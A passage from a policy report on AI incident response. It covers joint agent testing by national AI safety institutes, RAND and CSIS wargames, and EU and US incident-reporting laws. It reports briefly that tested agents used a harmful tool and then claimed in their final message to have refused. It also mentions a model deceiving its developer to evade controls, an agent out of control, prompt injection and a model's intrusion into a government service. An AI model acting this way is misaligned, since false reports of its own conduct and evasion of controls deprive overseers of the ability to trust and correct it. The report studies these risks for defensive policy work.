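Britain led the cybersecurity strand, in which UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two downloadable models, E and F. The agents attempted the 40 Cybench puzzles and 79 easier ones from a benchmark called Intercode, ten times each. In one baseline, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode puzzles and 10.5% of Cybench, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. The institutes then changed one setting at a time:

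- **Working space.** They doubled the amount of text an agent could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words). It solved almost nothing more. Model E often used up its allowance by repeating itself, while Model F tended to give up.
- **Tools.** When they removed one of the agents' programming tools, the agents usually found a way to do the same work through another. Success fell only slightly, but the agents used far more tokens.
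- **Instructions.** Telling the agents to reason in a more structured way did not help.
- **Temperature.** Model E's Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while Model F's hardly changed.

The key findings in the same report list Model F as the one that declined, and UK AISI's summary repeats this. The detailed results point to Model E, so somebody probably swapped the letters. Model F had two other settings that limited its randomness, which likely explains the difference. A team that copied only the temperature would not have reproduced this test.

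Faults in the test environment probably mattered more. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one puzzle the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required a download that the test machine could not reach, and neither agent solved it. These faults make a model look less capable than it is, and for a government assessing risk, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

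The agents were also inconsistent. On 57% of the Intercode puzzles, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Seah and colleagues found that going beyond five attempts did little to reduce the uncertainty. However, the main results on fraud and leaks come from a single run in each language, so a gap of a few points in the table above means very little.

### No ranking and no certificate

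The members have been consistent about the exercises' purpose. In the second, they warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the third was aimed at improving testing methods, "not ranking models". Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* says the institute hoped to "seed a common approach" to testing the safety of advanced models in many languages.

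This order seems right. A developer could easily dismiss a joint finding if the institutes behind it couldn't agree on the score for a maths test, and after the first exercise they knew how to reach that agreement. But the same approach limits how others can use the results. The network named the models in the first two exercises but concealed them in the third, so a bank that uses Model B for customer service has no way of knowing that it does.

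### Findings without an owner

None of the published accounts mentions an institute telling the developer of Model A or Model B what its agent had done. Someone may have done so privately, and Model A's developer could have used the Telugu results to improve its safeguards. Notification is harder with downloadable models because, even if the developer publishes a better version, organisations that run their own copies have to hear about it and install it.

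The accounts don't mention any change to a national response procedure either, although one finding seems to justify one. South Korea's team saw agents use a harmful tool and then state in their final message that they had refused the request. Singapore's team saw much the same in Hindi. An officer who read only the final message after an incident would conclude that nothing had happened. Seah and colleagues conclude that testers should examine every step an agent takes. The equivalent playbook instruction would be for the duty officer to save and read the log of the agent's actions before deciding whether there has been an incident.

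The members could probably reach each other quickly in an emergency, since their experts met weekly during the first exercise. It is less clear whether they have a formal channel for urgent findings. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's institute, proposes withholding jailbreak methods from the public but suggests that the methods "could be securely transmitted" to developers or to government institutes such as the network's members. It gives no deadline or contact point. The members discussed the subject in San Diego but did not settle how much evaluators should share about tests of dangerous capabilities, which UK AISI listed as an open question in February 2026.

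### The network in 2026

The network does not appear to have run a fourth joint exercise, but South Korea and Singapore ran a smaller one by themselves. Werner (2026) reported on it in January in *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*. The two countries gave agents twelve realistic office tasks without any attacker. Singapore AISI says the agents sometimes completed a task correctly but still mishandled the data, so a test that checked only task completion would have missed the leak.

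The network has moved on to written guidance, and in July 2026 it finished its first best-practice document, for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) includes several lessons from the exercises, such as checking automated scores against human ones and recording every change to a prompt. It excludes red-teaming and tests of agents, though it says much of the advice also applies to agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of that month's meeting in Seoul, says the members will turn to agents next. It does not mention another joint test or an arrangement for sharing incidents.

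The United States is still a member, and its centre hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST said in February that the centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement. Those aims are compatible with another joint test, but the United States has not led one since the first.

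## Crisis exercises for officials and lawmakers

Tabletop exercises can also test how senior officials and lawmakers would handle a national crisis involving AI. Players take the roles of these leaders and debate a response. American research institutes have run dozens of these games since 2025, and players have repeatedly asked for playbooks they think the government lacks.

### RAND's societal-warfare games

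RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. RAND is a non-profit research institute that has long worked on American defence policy. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. They acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis.

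In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign inside the United States that exploits people's grievances about AI, mainly that it takes jobs and isn't safe. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. This is hard to handle under existing procedures because each part seems to fall to a different organization, and someone has to notice that the events are connected. Local police would handle a protest outside a data centre, the FBI and CISA would investigate an intrusion, and social media companies would deal with fake accounts.

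RAND used its "Day After" exercises for nuclear proliferation before applying them to attacks on information systems, as its *Strategic Information Warfare* recounts. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, used for AI crises. Ten to 16 players meet without preparation, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss aims and options. In a second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and at the end the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first decisions.

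A notetaker records the main issues in the discussion, the capabilities players wanted and the playbooks they thought should be written. The notes also cover needs that the discussion only implied. If the player acting as Homeland Security secretary said, "I'd call the governor, but I don't know what I'm allowed to tell him," the notetaker could record a missing playbook even though nobody had asked for one. RAND analysts who watched the games then compare notes across sessions to find recurring points. Notetakers in the societal-warfare games used a standard template, which makes the sessions easier to compare, but the analysts still have to decide what an ambiguous remark implied.

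### Attribution, states and missing playbooks

The players in the societal-warfare games struggled to work out who was responsible quickly enough for the answer to be useful. In Smith and colleagues' four games, the right response depended on that answer. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. Players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war and the United States should act to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want China in an international coalition. If the culprit was an AI agent outside anyone's control, it would need China's help within days to lock down networks. It would be hard for a government to cooperate closely with China while mobilising against it.

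The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. This list is probably the most useful result for playbook writers, because a duty officer could start on it before the investigators have finished.

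The players didn't know which systems to disconnect first. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical-infrastructure sectors, which is far too broad to use in deciding which pumping station to take offline. They also doubted that the government could shut down selected systems at short notice. The government would need help from the companies that make and run those systems, some of which are abroad.

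RAND reports that U.S. state and local officials may face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved. It recommends naming a lead for campaigns that cross jurisdictions. The finding is plausible, but RAND's summary doesn't list any state or local officials among the players, and everyone in the game played a federal role, so it seems to reflect mostly a federal view of what state and local officials would experience.

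RAND also recommends "structured playbooks for risk management and incident response", but doesn't say which agency should write them. Its other games have led to similar requests:

- RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games, held between June 2025 and February 2026. Two of the scenarios are about energy in Europe and on the Korean peninsula, though these too are an American institute's games and not exercises by the governments concerned.
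- RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also covers 26 games, with players from the United States, Europe and Asia. It recommends playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies, from routine information-sharing to emergency intervention. (Both reports use a scenario called Business and Civil Society, so some of the games may be the same.)

### Members of Congress against a simulated Beijing

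On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a war game for members of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with China. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) names three Republicans and two Democrats among the players, including Michael McCaul, who led the members taking part.

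CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the game. The members played Washington. Beijing's moves came from Red Kraken, an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the summer of 2027, a huge Chinese military exercise cuts Taiwan off, and American intelligence detects preparations to attack the transport networks that US forces would need. (American intelligence agencies had assessed earlier in 2026 that China was not planning to invade that year, Defense One notes.)

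Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. The five conventional targets were ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five, which CSIS called the AI layer, were credential theft, misinformation, sensor tampering, logistics software and prompt injection. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

In the first move, the members spread their defences widely, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. In the second, they protected the main transport hubs, so the agent attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers with the government. In the third, it attacked undefended AI software that forecasts demand, schedules cargo and chooses routes. Its targets included the training data, the information fed into the models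 and the steps where a person approves a decision.

The third attack would be the hardest to detect. If a corrupted forecast sends trucks to the wrong depot, staff may blame bad luck for days, whereas a closed port is obvious to everyone. CSIS recommends that federal contracts require operators to limit what AI agents can do, keep manual procedures for working without the software, and test whether they can return to an earlier version of a model. A response playbook could include the manual procedures and the test with little change.

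The rules favour an attacker who concentrates tokens on a few targets, which makes the agent's success less impressive. Suppose each side had 20 tokens. A defender who spread them evenly would have two on each target, and an attacker who put five on each of four targets would win all four. CSIS doesn't give the actual number, but its conclusion that the attacker moves towards whatever the defender neglects partly follows from the scoring.

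The organisers asked reporters to leave before play began so that members could speak freely, and CSIS describes the members' decisions only in outline. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) reproduces press coverage of what McCaul took from the exercise. He wasn't sure the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of agents like Red Kraken. He also thought Taiwan was badly prepared and wanted to explore including cyber weapons in foreign military sales. He doesn't mention logistics software in the remarks the committee reproduces.

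CSIS also asked Congress to replace the short renewals of the 2015 information-sharing law with a lasting one.

### How Cyber Storm records a finding

CISA's national exercise, Cyber Storm, has a more thorough process for turning exercise results into corrections. In April 2024, more than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations spent three days on its ninth edition. The scenario did not focus on AI; attackers exploited badly configured cloud services, mainly in food and agriculture. The players, who ranged from customer service staff to lawyers and executives, stayed at their normal workplaces and used their own organisations' plans.

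CISA's after-action report, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), is based on discoveries made while designing the exercise, observations during play, questionnaires, debriefs and a later meeting about the results. It has eight findings. Each describes what players experienced and then lists participants' recommendations, usually for a particular kind of organisation, such as cloud customers or cloud providers.

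Most participants had never examined their contracts with cloud providers in depth, and many were surprised to learn how little of a customer's data a provider can see during an incident. The report therefore recommends that customers check whether their contract gives them the support they would need. A benefits agency whose chatbot runs on a supplier's servers could check its contract the same day.

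The report is also more specific than the RAND games about federal and state bodies, perhaps because 13 states took part or observed. If an attack hit a state's tax, health and transport departments together, the state might have to report it separately to several federal departments. Participants recommended a single portal for initial incident reports. Eleven partner nations also took part, and the exercise revealed confusion over which CISA office they should call. The report recommends that CISA choose a lead for international coordination, which is about as close as it comes to making a specific body responsible for a fix.

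Many recommendations have no deadline and begin with "the federal government should", which lets each agency wait for another to act. But CISA does record what the exercise failed to test, which gives the planners of the next one a place to start. Players ran out of time before they could fully activate the group that would coordinate the federal response.

The AI games lack several of these steps. RAND's players mostly represent offices they don't hold, so few can correct a plan once they are back at work. The method Smith and colleagues describe relies on notetakers and a closing discussion, but has no questionnaire in which players could dispute the notes. CSIS published recommendations but no detailed record of the observations behind them. Neither RAND nor CSIS can make an agency act, but both could address each recommendation to a particular office.

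Some of the difference is unavoidable. Cyber Storm's players could test existing plans, whereas RAND's players said the United States had not done the thinking needed to plan for an uncontrolled AI agent. A two-hour game is also short enough to repeat with a different group, while Cyber Storm runs only every other year.

### Do the games only confirm what their authors expected?

Sceptics can fairly object that a scripted game with invited players mostly shows what its designers already thought. Smith and colleagues withheld the attacker's identity and invited players to consider who was responsible, so their finding that players considered attribution important is unsurprising. They also designed the game to learn which playbooks players thought were missing, which made them unlikely to conclude that the government has enough.

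The choice of players adds to the problem. RAND began with officials whose offices worked on AI policy, then widened the list to other national-security agencies and to people recommended by invitees and its own experts. According to Smith and colleagues' participant figures, analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places. Colleagues of the scenario's writers therefore helped to play it, and RAND analysts then decided which remarks counted as findings.

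One of the societal-warfare findings seems especially weak. RAND says players "found" that hostile messages succeed because their audiences already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. But no members of the public received messages in these games. The players were giving their opinion about a story that assumed public distrust.

An opponent that adapts, like Red Kraken, is a partial remedy, since nobody has to write all its moves in advance. But Red Kraken was trained partly on CSIS's own studies of cyber strategy, so it may have reproduced some of the authors' expectations. A single game, with no real Chinese decisions to compare it with, can't demonstrate how well an agent can mimic Beijing, though CSIS claims it did.

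The games can still show where informed people get stuck and which of their plans are incompatible, though not how likely a crisis is or which response would work. The conflict between mobilising against China and asking for its help would be real even if the designers had expected it. Players can also make choices that a script leaves open. The newsletter post *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes another RAND game, about a Chinese AI system for cyber operations, in which many players argued for sabotaging the system before the United States lost its chance. That is a useful warning about how officials might behave under pressure, though the briefing the players received surely influenced them.

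RAND is sometimes suitably cautious about its findings. Smith and colleagues say that judging which policies are best will take more runs of each scenario, and RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents early results from a different game as observations and hypotheses. RAND states its recommendations from the societal-warfare games much more confidently.

Cyber Storm shows that an exercise can surprise its organisers. Cloud providers had staff ready to answer players' requests for help, but they received considerably fewer than CISA had anticipated. CISA suggests that organisations are slow to contact their providers, but says some may have had enough expertise of their own or not yet discovered that the cloud was involved.

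RAND could make this kind of surprise easier to notice by publishing its expectations before the first session and telling some groups at the start who the attacker is. It could also report officials' answers separately from analysts'. In Smith and colleagues' exercises, all 11 members of the fourth group were current or former officials, while the third group had one official and 11 analysts. If people who have held the relevant jobs can't say who has the authority to shut down a data centre, that is much stronger evidence of a missing procedure than the same answer from researchers.

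## Who must be told, and how fast

A playbook has to name the people who may switch off a system and the authorities that must be told about a failure. As of December 2026, hardly any law requires an organisation to report a weakness it has found only in a test. Most reporting duties begin when something goes wrong in real use, and several of the most relevant have yet to take effect.

### The rules side by side

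Who must report an incident depends on the law. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, and CIRCIA, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, bind organisations that run essential services, such as power companies. The EU's AI Act mainly binds the company that supplies the AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind the developers of the largest models.

| Law and date of application | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Is a flaw found in a test enough? |
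|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55: August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No, but it may have to go into the model's safety report |
| AI Act, Article 73: in practice December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Set by each member state | No, but a separate duty covers dangerous systems |
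| NIS2: October 2024, through national laws | Significant incident at an essential or important organisation | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | National cyber response team or authority | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for essential organisations | No |
| SB 53: January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; police or a safety agency for imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Rarely |
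| RAISE Act: January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Rarely |
| CIRCIA: rule not yet final | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | No set fine; subpoena, then court | No |

Both articles of the AI Act define a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

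Article 55 covers only the most capable general-purpose models and sets no reporting deadline in days. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

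Under Article 73, the supplier of a high-risk system must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system probably caused it, and no later than the deadlines in the table. If time is short, it can send an incomplete report first. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the authority seven days to act on the report, and still lists 2 August 2026 as the starting date. But an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including the ones that define them, so Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to until those rules start. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as managing the electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

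The penalty for ignoring Article 73 is also less clear than many summaries suggest. The Act lets authorities fine suppliers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching any of the duties it lists, but Article 73 isn't on that list, so national law has to set the amount.

California counts four kinds of events as critical safety incidents: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, but kept a much shorter reporting deadline.

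CIRCIA has taken the longest to arrive. Congress passed it in 2022, and CISA sent a final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and the final text and starting date are not public. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) projects that the rule will take effect in early 2027. Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that it could cover about 316,000 organisations. They would have to keep records of an incident for two years.

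### Does a weakness found in a test count?

CIRCIA counts an event as an incident only if it "actually" jeopardises information or a system. The definition in NIST's SP 800-61 is broader and includes imminent danger. An authorised test doesn't qualify under either definition, because both require that the danger arise without lawful authority.

NIS2 is a little broader. An incident is significant if it has caused severe disruption or "is capable of" causing it, so a company may have to report an attack that it stopped before any severe disruption. But the incident must have compromised the company's data or services, which excludes a flaw that testers find and nobody has exploited. The company may report such a flaw voluntarily, as it may report a near-miss.

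Under the AI Act, a test finding is not a serious incident, because it hasn't led to any harm. But a test could easily reveal that a high-risk system poses an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and Article 20 requires the supplier to inform the authorities immediately once it knows this. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the organisation using the system, which must also stop using it. Both duties share the delay to 2027 and 2028. Readers who rely on guides to Article 73, which covers serious incidents, may therefore wrongly conclude that test findings never have to be reported.

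Developers of general-purpose models that have signed the code of practice give the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. If a test seriously undermines that explanation, the developer has to update the report. The AI Office may therefore learn of a finding even if no incident has occurred, but it will learn about the model's general risks and probably not about a vulnerability in one customer's software.

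SB 53 requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Unusually, the law excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring it out, though the same deception would count if engineers noticed it during ordinary work. This exception makes sense as a way to avoid punishing developers for testing, but it means a developer could discover something alarming in a well-designed test and not have to report it as an incident. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which might mention the finding.

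Making every finding reportable would be a mistake. No authority could do much with the 1,335 biased answers from Singapore's in-person round, and OpenAI fixed the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, although no law required anyone to report them. The harder cases are serious flaws that stay unfixed. A duty to report those after, say, 30 days would produce far fewer reports and give an authority specific problems to follow up.

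Such a duty would need definitions that don't exist yet. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of MIT slides, Thompson lists questions that NIST might help answer, including what should count as an AI incident, a hazard or a near-miss. He also asks how to move beyond voluntary disclosures and media reports, and notes that most incidents of AI harm go unreported.

### A flaw on Monday and an attack on Thursday

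Suppose a power company supplies electricity in Germany and owns a smaller utility in New York State. Both control rooms use an AI assistant that finds procedures and drafts instructions for field crews. A software firm built the assistant on a frontier model from a developer in California.

In a joint test on Monday 7 December 2026, the company and a government institute find that an outsider can get the assistant to change a draft instruction without the control room noticing. On Thursday at 9 am, the German control room realises that an attacker has used the same flaw. A crew has disconnected the wrong substation and 30,000 homes have lost power. The New York utility finds altered instructions the same day and has a shorter outage. Engineers restore the supply within four hours, and nobody is hurt.

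On Monday, none of the laws in the table requires the power company to tell anyone. It should still call the software firm, which should call the model's developer, and somebody should warn the New York utility. The power company could also voluntarily notify the German cybersecurity agency, and the New York utility could notify CISA. A good playbook would have the duty officer turn off the drafting function until the software firm has repaired it. Turning it off would have prevented the outage here.

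The table below gives the deadlines after Thursday's discovery, including those under rules not yet in force. It assumes the software firm and the developer also learn of the attack on Thursday, and it counts calendar days without adjusting for weekends.

| Deadline | Who reports | To whom | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 11 December, 9 am | Power company | German cybersecurity agency | NIS2 early warning |
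| Saturday 12 December | Model developer | EU AI Office | Code of practice, if the disruption was serious and irreversible |
| Saturday 12 December | Software firm | German market surveillance authority | Article 73, once in force, on the same condition |
| Sunday 13 December, 9 am | Power company | German cybersecurity agency | NIS2 fuller notification |
| Sunday 13 December | New York utility | CISA | CIRCIA, once in force |
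| Tuesday 15 December | Model developer | EU AI Office | Code of practice, if this was a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model |
| 13 January 2027 | Power company | German cybersecurity agency | NIS2 final report, if the notification went in on Sunday |

Only the NIS2 deadlines are certain. In the early warning, the company mainly has to state whether it suspects an attack and whether other countries may be affected, so it can write the warning before it understands much about the incident. The agency should reply within 24 hours where possible, and the company can ask it for advice.

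The developer's position is much less clear. Most people would call a blackout of 30,000 homes serious, but it's hard to call it irreversible when power returned the same morning. On a strict reading, Europe's shortest AI reporting deadlines would not cover most power cuts. The five-day deadline might apply instead, but the developer could argue that the attacker exploited the software firm's product, not the model.

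The developer's deadlines also start running only when it learns that its model was involved. If the power company spends the weekend restoring its systems and doesn't call the developer until Monday, those deadlines fall four days later. From December 2027, a power company using a high-risk system will have to tell the system's supplier immediately about a serious incident. Until then the contract has to cover this, and most of Cyber Storm's participants had never read their contracts closely.

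The developer would probably not have to report this incident to California under SB 53, because nobody died, nobody stole the model and the damage is far below $1 billion. Even if a patient at home had died when a ventilator stopped, the developer could argue that an attacker's misuse of an assistant isn't a loss of control over the model. Under the EU's code, the developer might have to report the same death within ten days.

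### Where the rules get in each other's way

It is debatable whether the assistant is high-risk under the AI Act, which covers AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. A supplier could say that its product only drafts text and that a person approves each instruction. An authority could reply that the crews had stopped checking the drafts months earlier. The software firm needs to settle this before an incident, because two days is too short to settle it afterwards.

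The definitions also differ when there is no attacker. Suppose the assistant makes a mistake and the crew disconnects the same substation. NIS2 would probably still apply, because it covers any event that compromises a service, but CIRCIA probably wouldn't. The AI Act expressly covers malfunctions if the harm is serious enough. A playbook that starts with "has there been an attack?" could therefore lead the German office to fail to file a required report.

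Article 73 bars a supplier from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has told the authorities first. This protects evidence, but after an attack the software firm will want to change the assistant within hours. The easiest solution is to save a copy of the system and its logs, tell the authority what is about to change, and then make the repair. The playbook needs to list these steps in order because an engineer working at night may not think of them.

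American companies face further deadlines. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that defence contractors with security clearance must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, and that listed companies have four days to disclose an incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These are working days, counted from when the company decides that the incident matters to investors. Some electricity rules require a report within an hour. The SEC disclosure is public, so if the software firm's other customers still have the flaw, the company has to describe the incident without helping someone attack them.

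The power company's final report under NIS2 has to cover the likely root cause, so the German agency will probably find out that the company had known about the flaw since Monday's test, three days before Thursday's incident. A record showing that somebody received the finding on Monday and restricted the assistant that afternoon would protect the company better than having no written findings, though some lawyers may conclude otherwise.

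### Common forms

Reporting would be easier for companies if the authorities at least asked the same questions. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting template, and said it wanted them to align with the common reporting framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The template has five sections and should give authorities across the EU comparable data, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Another firm, Latham & Watkins (2025), notes that the draft also covers how Article 73 interacts with reporting duties under other EU laws.

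Article 73 removes some duplicate reporting. If a supplier of a listed high-risk system already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The power company already reports under NIS2, so it might benefit if it had built the assistant itself. The software firm would benefit only if it had an equivalent duty of its own.

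CISA introduced a more detailed voluntary form on 9 November 2026. Operators use it to state whether an incident involved malware, hacking, social engineering or an insider, and to describe attackers' techniques in a standard vocabulary, so that CISA can spot related attacks more easily. The form would suit Thursday's attack well, but it is less obvious what an operator would enter for an AI agent that did damage without an attacker.

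A common form reduces paperwork, but it doesn't determine whether a company has to report. The German office and the New York utility could make the same mistake and fill in identical forms, but only one of them might have a duty to report it.

### One place to report

The case for a single reporting point is strongest in the first day after an incident, when the people who know what happened are also trying to repair it. Participants in Cyber Storm recommended a single portal for this reason. Federal reporting requirements are duplicative, and a federal council reviewed 52 existing or proposed ones in 2023, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (Bright Defense sells compliance services, so it benefits when the requirements are confusing). A single recipient would also be better able to spot a wider campaign.

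The US government says it is moving in this direction. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). A company that has already reported to another federal agency could skip the CIRCIA report, but only if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 that the EU's cybersecurity agency run a single entry point for reports under NIS2, the data protection law and three other laws, but not the AI Act.

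Companies told CISA that its proposed definition under CIRCIA would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents and lead it to collect sensitive information from victims, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). These companies have an interest in reporting less, but a central store of reports about weaknesses in the power grid would be worth stealing, and a small agency can overlook an urgent report among thousands of trivial ones.

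Authorities also want reports for different reasons. CISA mainly wants to warn other potential victims, whereas a market surveillance authority may order a product off the market. Companies would be less candid if a portal sent every report to both. A single portal with a separate form for each authority would probably keep most of the benefit of reporting in one place. A company would enter the basic facts once, see which authorities would receive them, and fill in the rest for each one separately. The company would still have to work out which laws applied, and no portal is likely to cover both Germany and New York.

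### What developers tell each other

Developers of frontier models share some findings through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which Anthropic offered its nuclear filter. According to the Forum's slides from NIST's May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members exchange information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and worrying capabilities in areas such as biological weapons or hacking. The Forum has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

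In the example, the California developer could use this arrangement on Monday to warn its competitors that their models might have the same weakness. That could protect more people than a report to any single government. But the power company isn't a member, and neither are most companies that build products on frontier models. They would learn of the problem only if one of the developers decided to tell its customers.

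The Forum distinguishes this exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after the event, and warns governments against rules under which sharing information accidentally triggers a duty to report. The concern is fair, because if an engineer's message to a competitor could trigger a 72-hour reporting deadline, the company's lawyers would want to approve the message first, which would delay the warning.

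Its warning against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis is less convincing, because NIS2 already requires very little in the first 24 hours and leaves the analysis for later, and Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. The Forum also cautions that a duty to report is no substitute for the ability to respond. On Thursday morning in the example, a way to run the control room without the assistant would be much more useful to the power company than a well-written notification.

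### The channel between Washington and Beijing

None of these rules requires one government to warn another about a dangerous AI incident. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for doing so. The White House referred to "SI incidents", meaning super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council referred to "AI incidents", in statements quoted by ChinaTechNews.com in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on AI, and Berkowitz reported that the two sides would meet again by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

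Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two governments' first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations. This arrangement means that senior officials regularly discuss AI, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could hold up work on the channel. Neither man's ministry would normally be the first to hear of a cyberattack, either.

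Bessent said that either side should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. But by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would qualify as an incident or what the recipient should do next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The players in RAND's Los Angeles scenario had this difficulty. A call from Beijing saying "this is our agent and we have lost control of it" would have changed their options, though they would still have had to decide whether to believe it.

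Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that governments should talk regularly before there is an emergency. Routine calls would at least show whether somebody answers at 3 am and whether the two sides translate "loss of control" the same way. The governments could also run a tabletop exercise over the same line to find out cheaply what is missing.

A more basic problem is that the governments may have no information to share. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, as *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo points out. Developers can report voluntarily to CAISSI or the NSA, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines. The Chinese state has far more power over companies, but several agencies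 split AI oversight, and some lack technical staff. Washington could therefore learn of an incident from the press at about the same time as Beijing. Other countries would be no better off. Australia, for example, heard late about an OpenAI model's intrusion into a government statistics service.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported a warm tone but continuing disputes over AI chips. The two governments then confirmed that their next AI dialogue would be on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that meeting took place or settled anything about the channel. In early December there was still no public threshold for an alert and no named office on either side to receive one.

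## The 2026 incidents that began in tests

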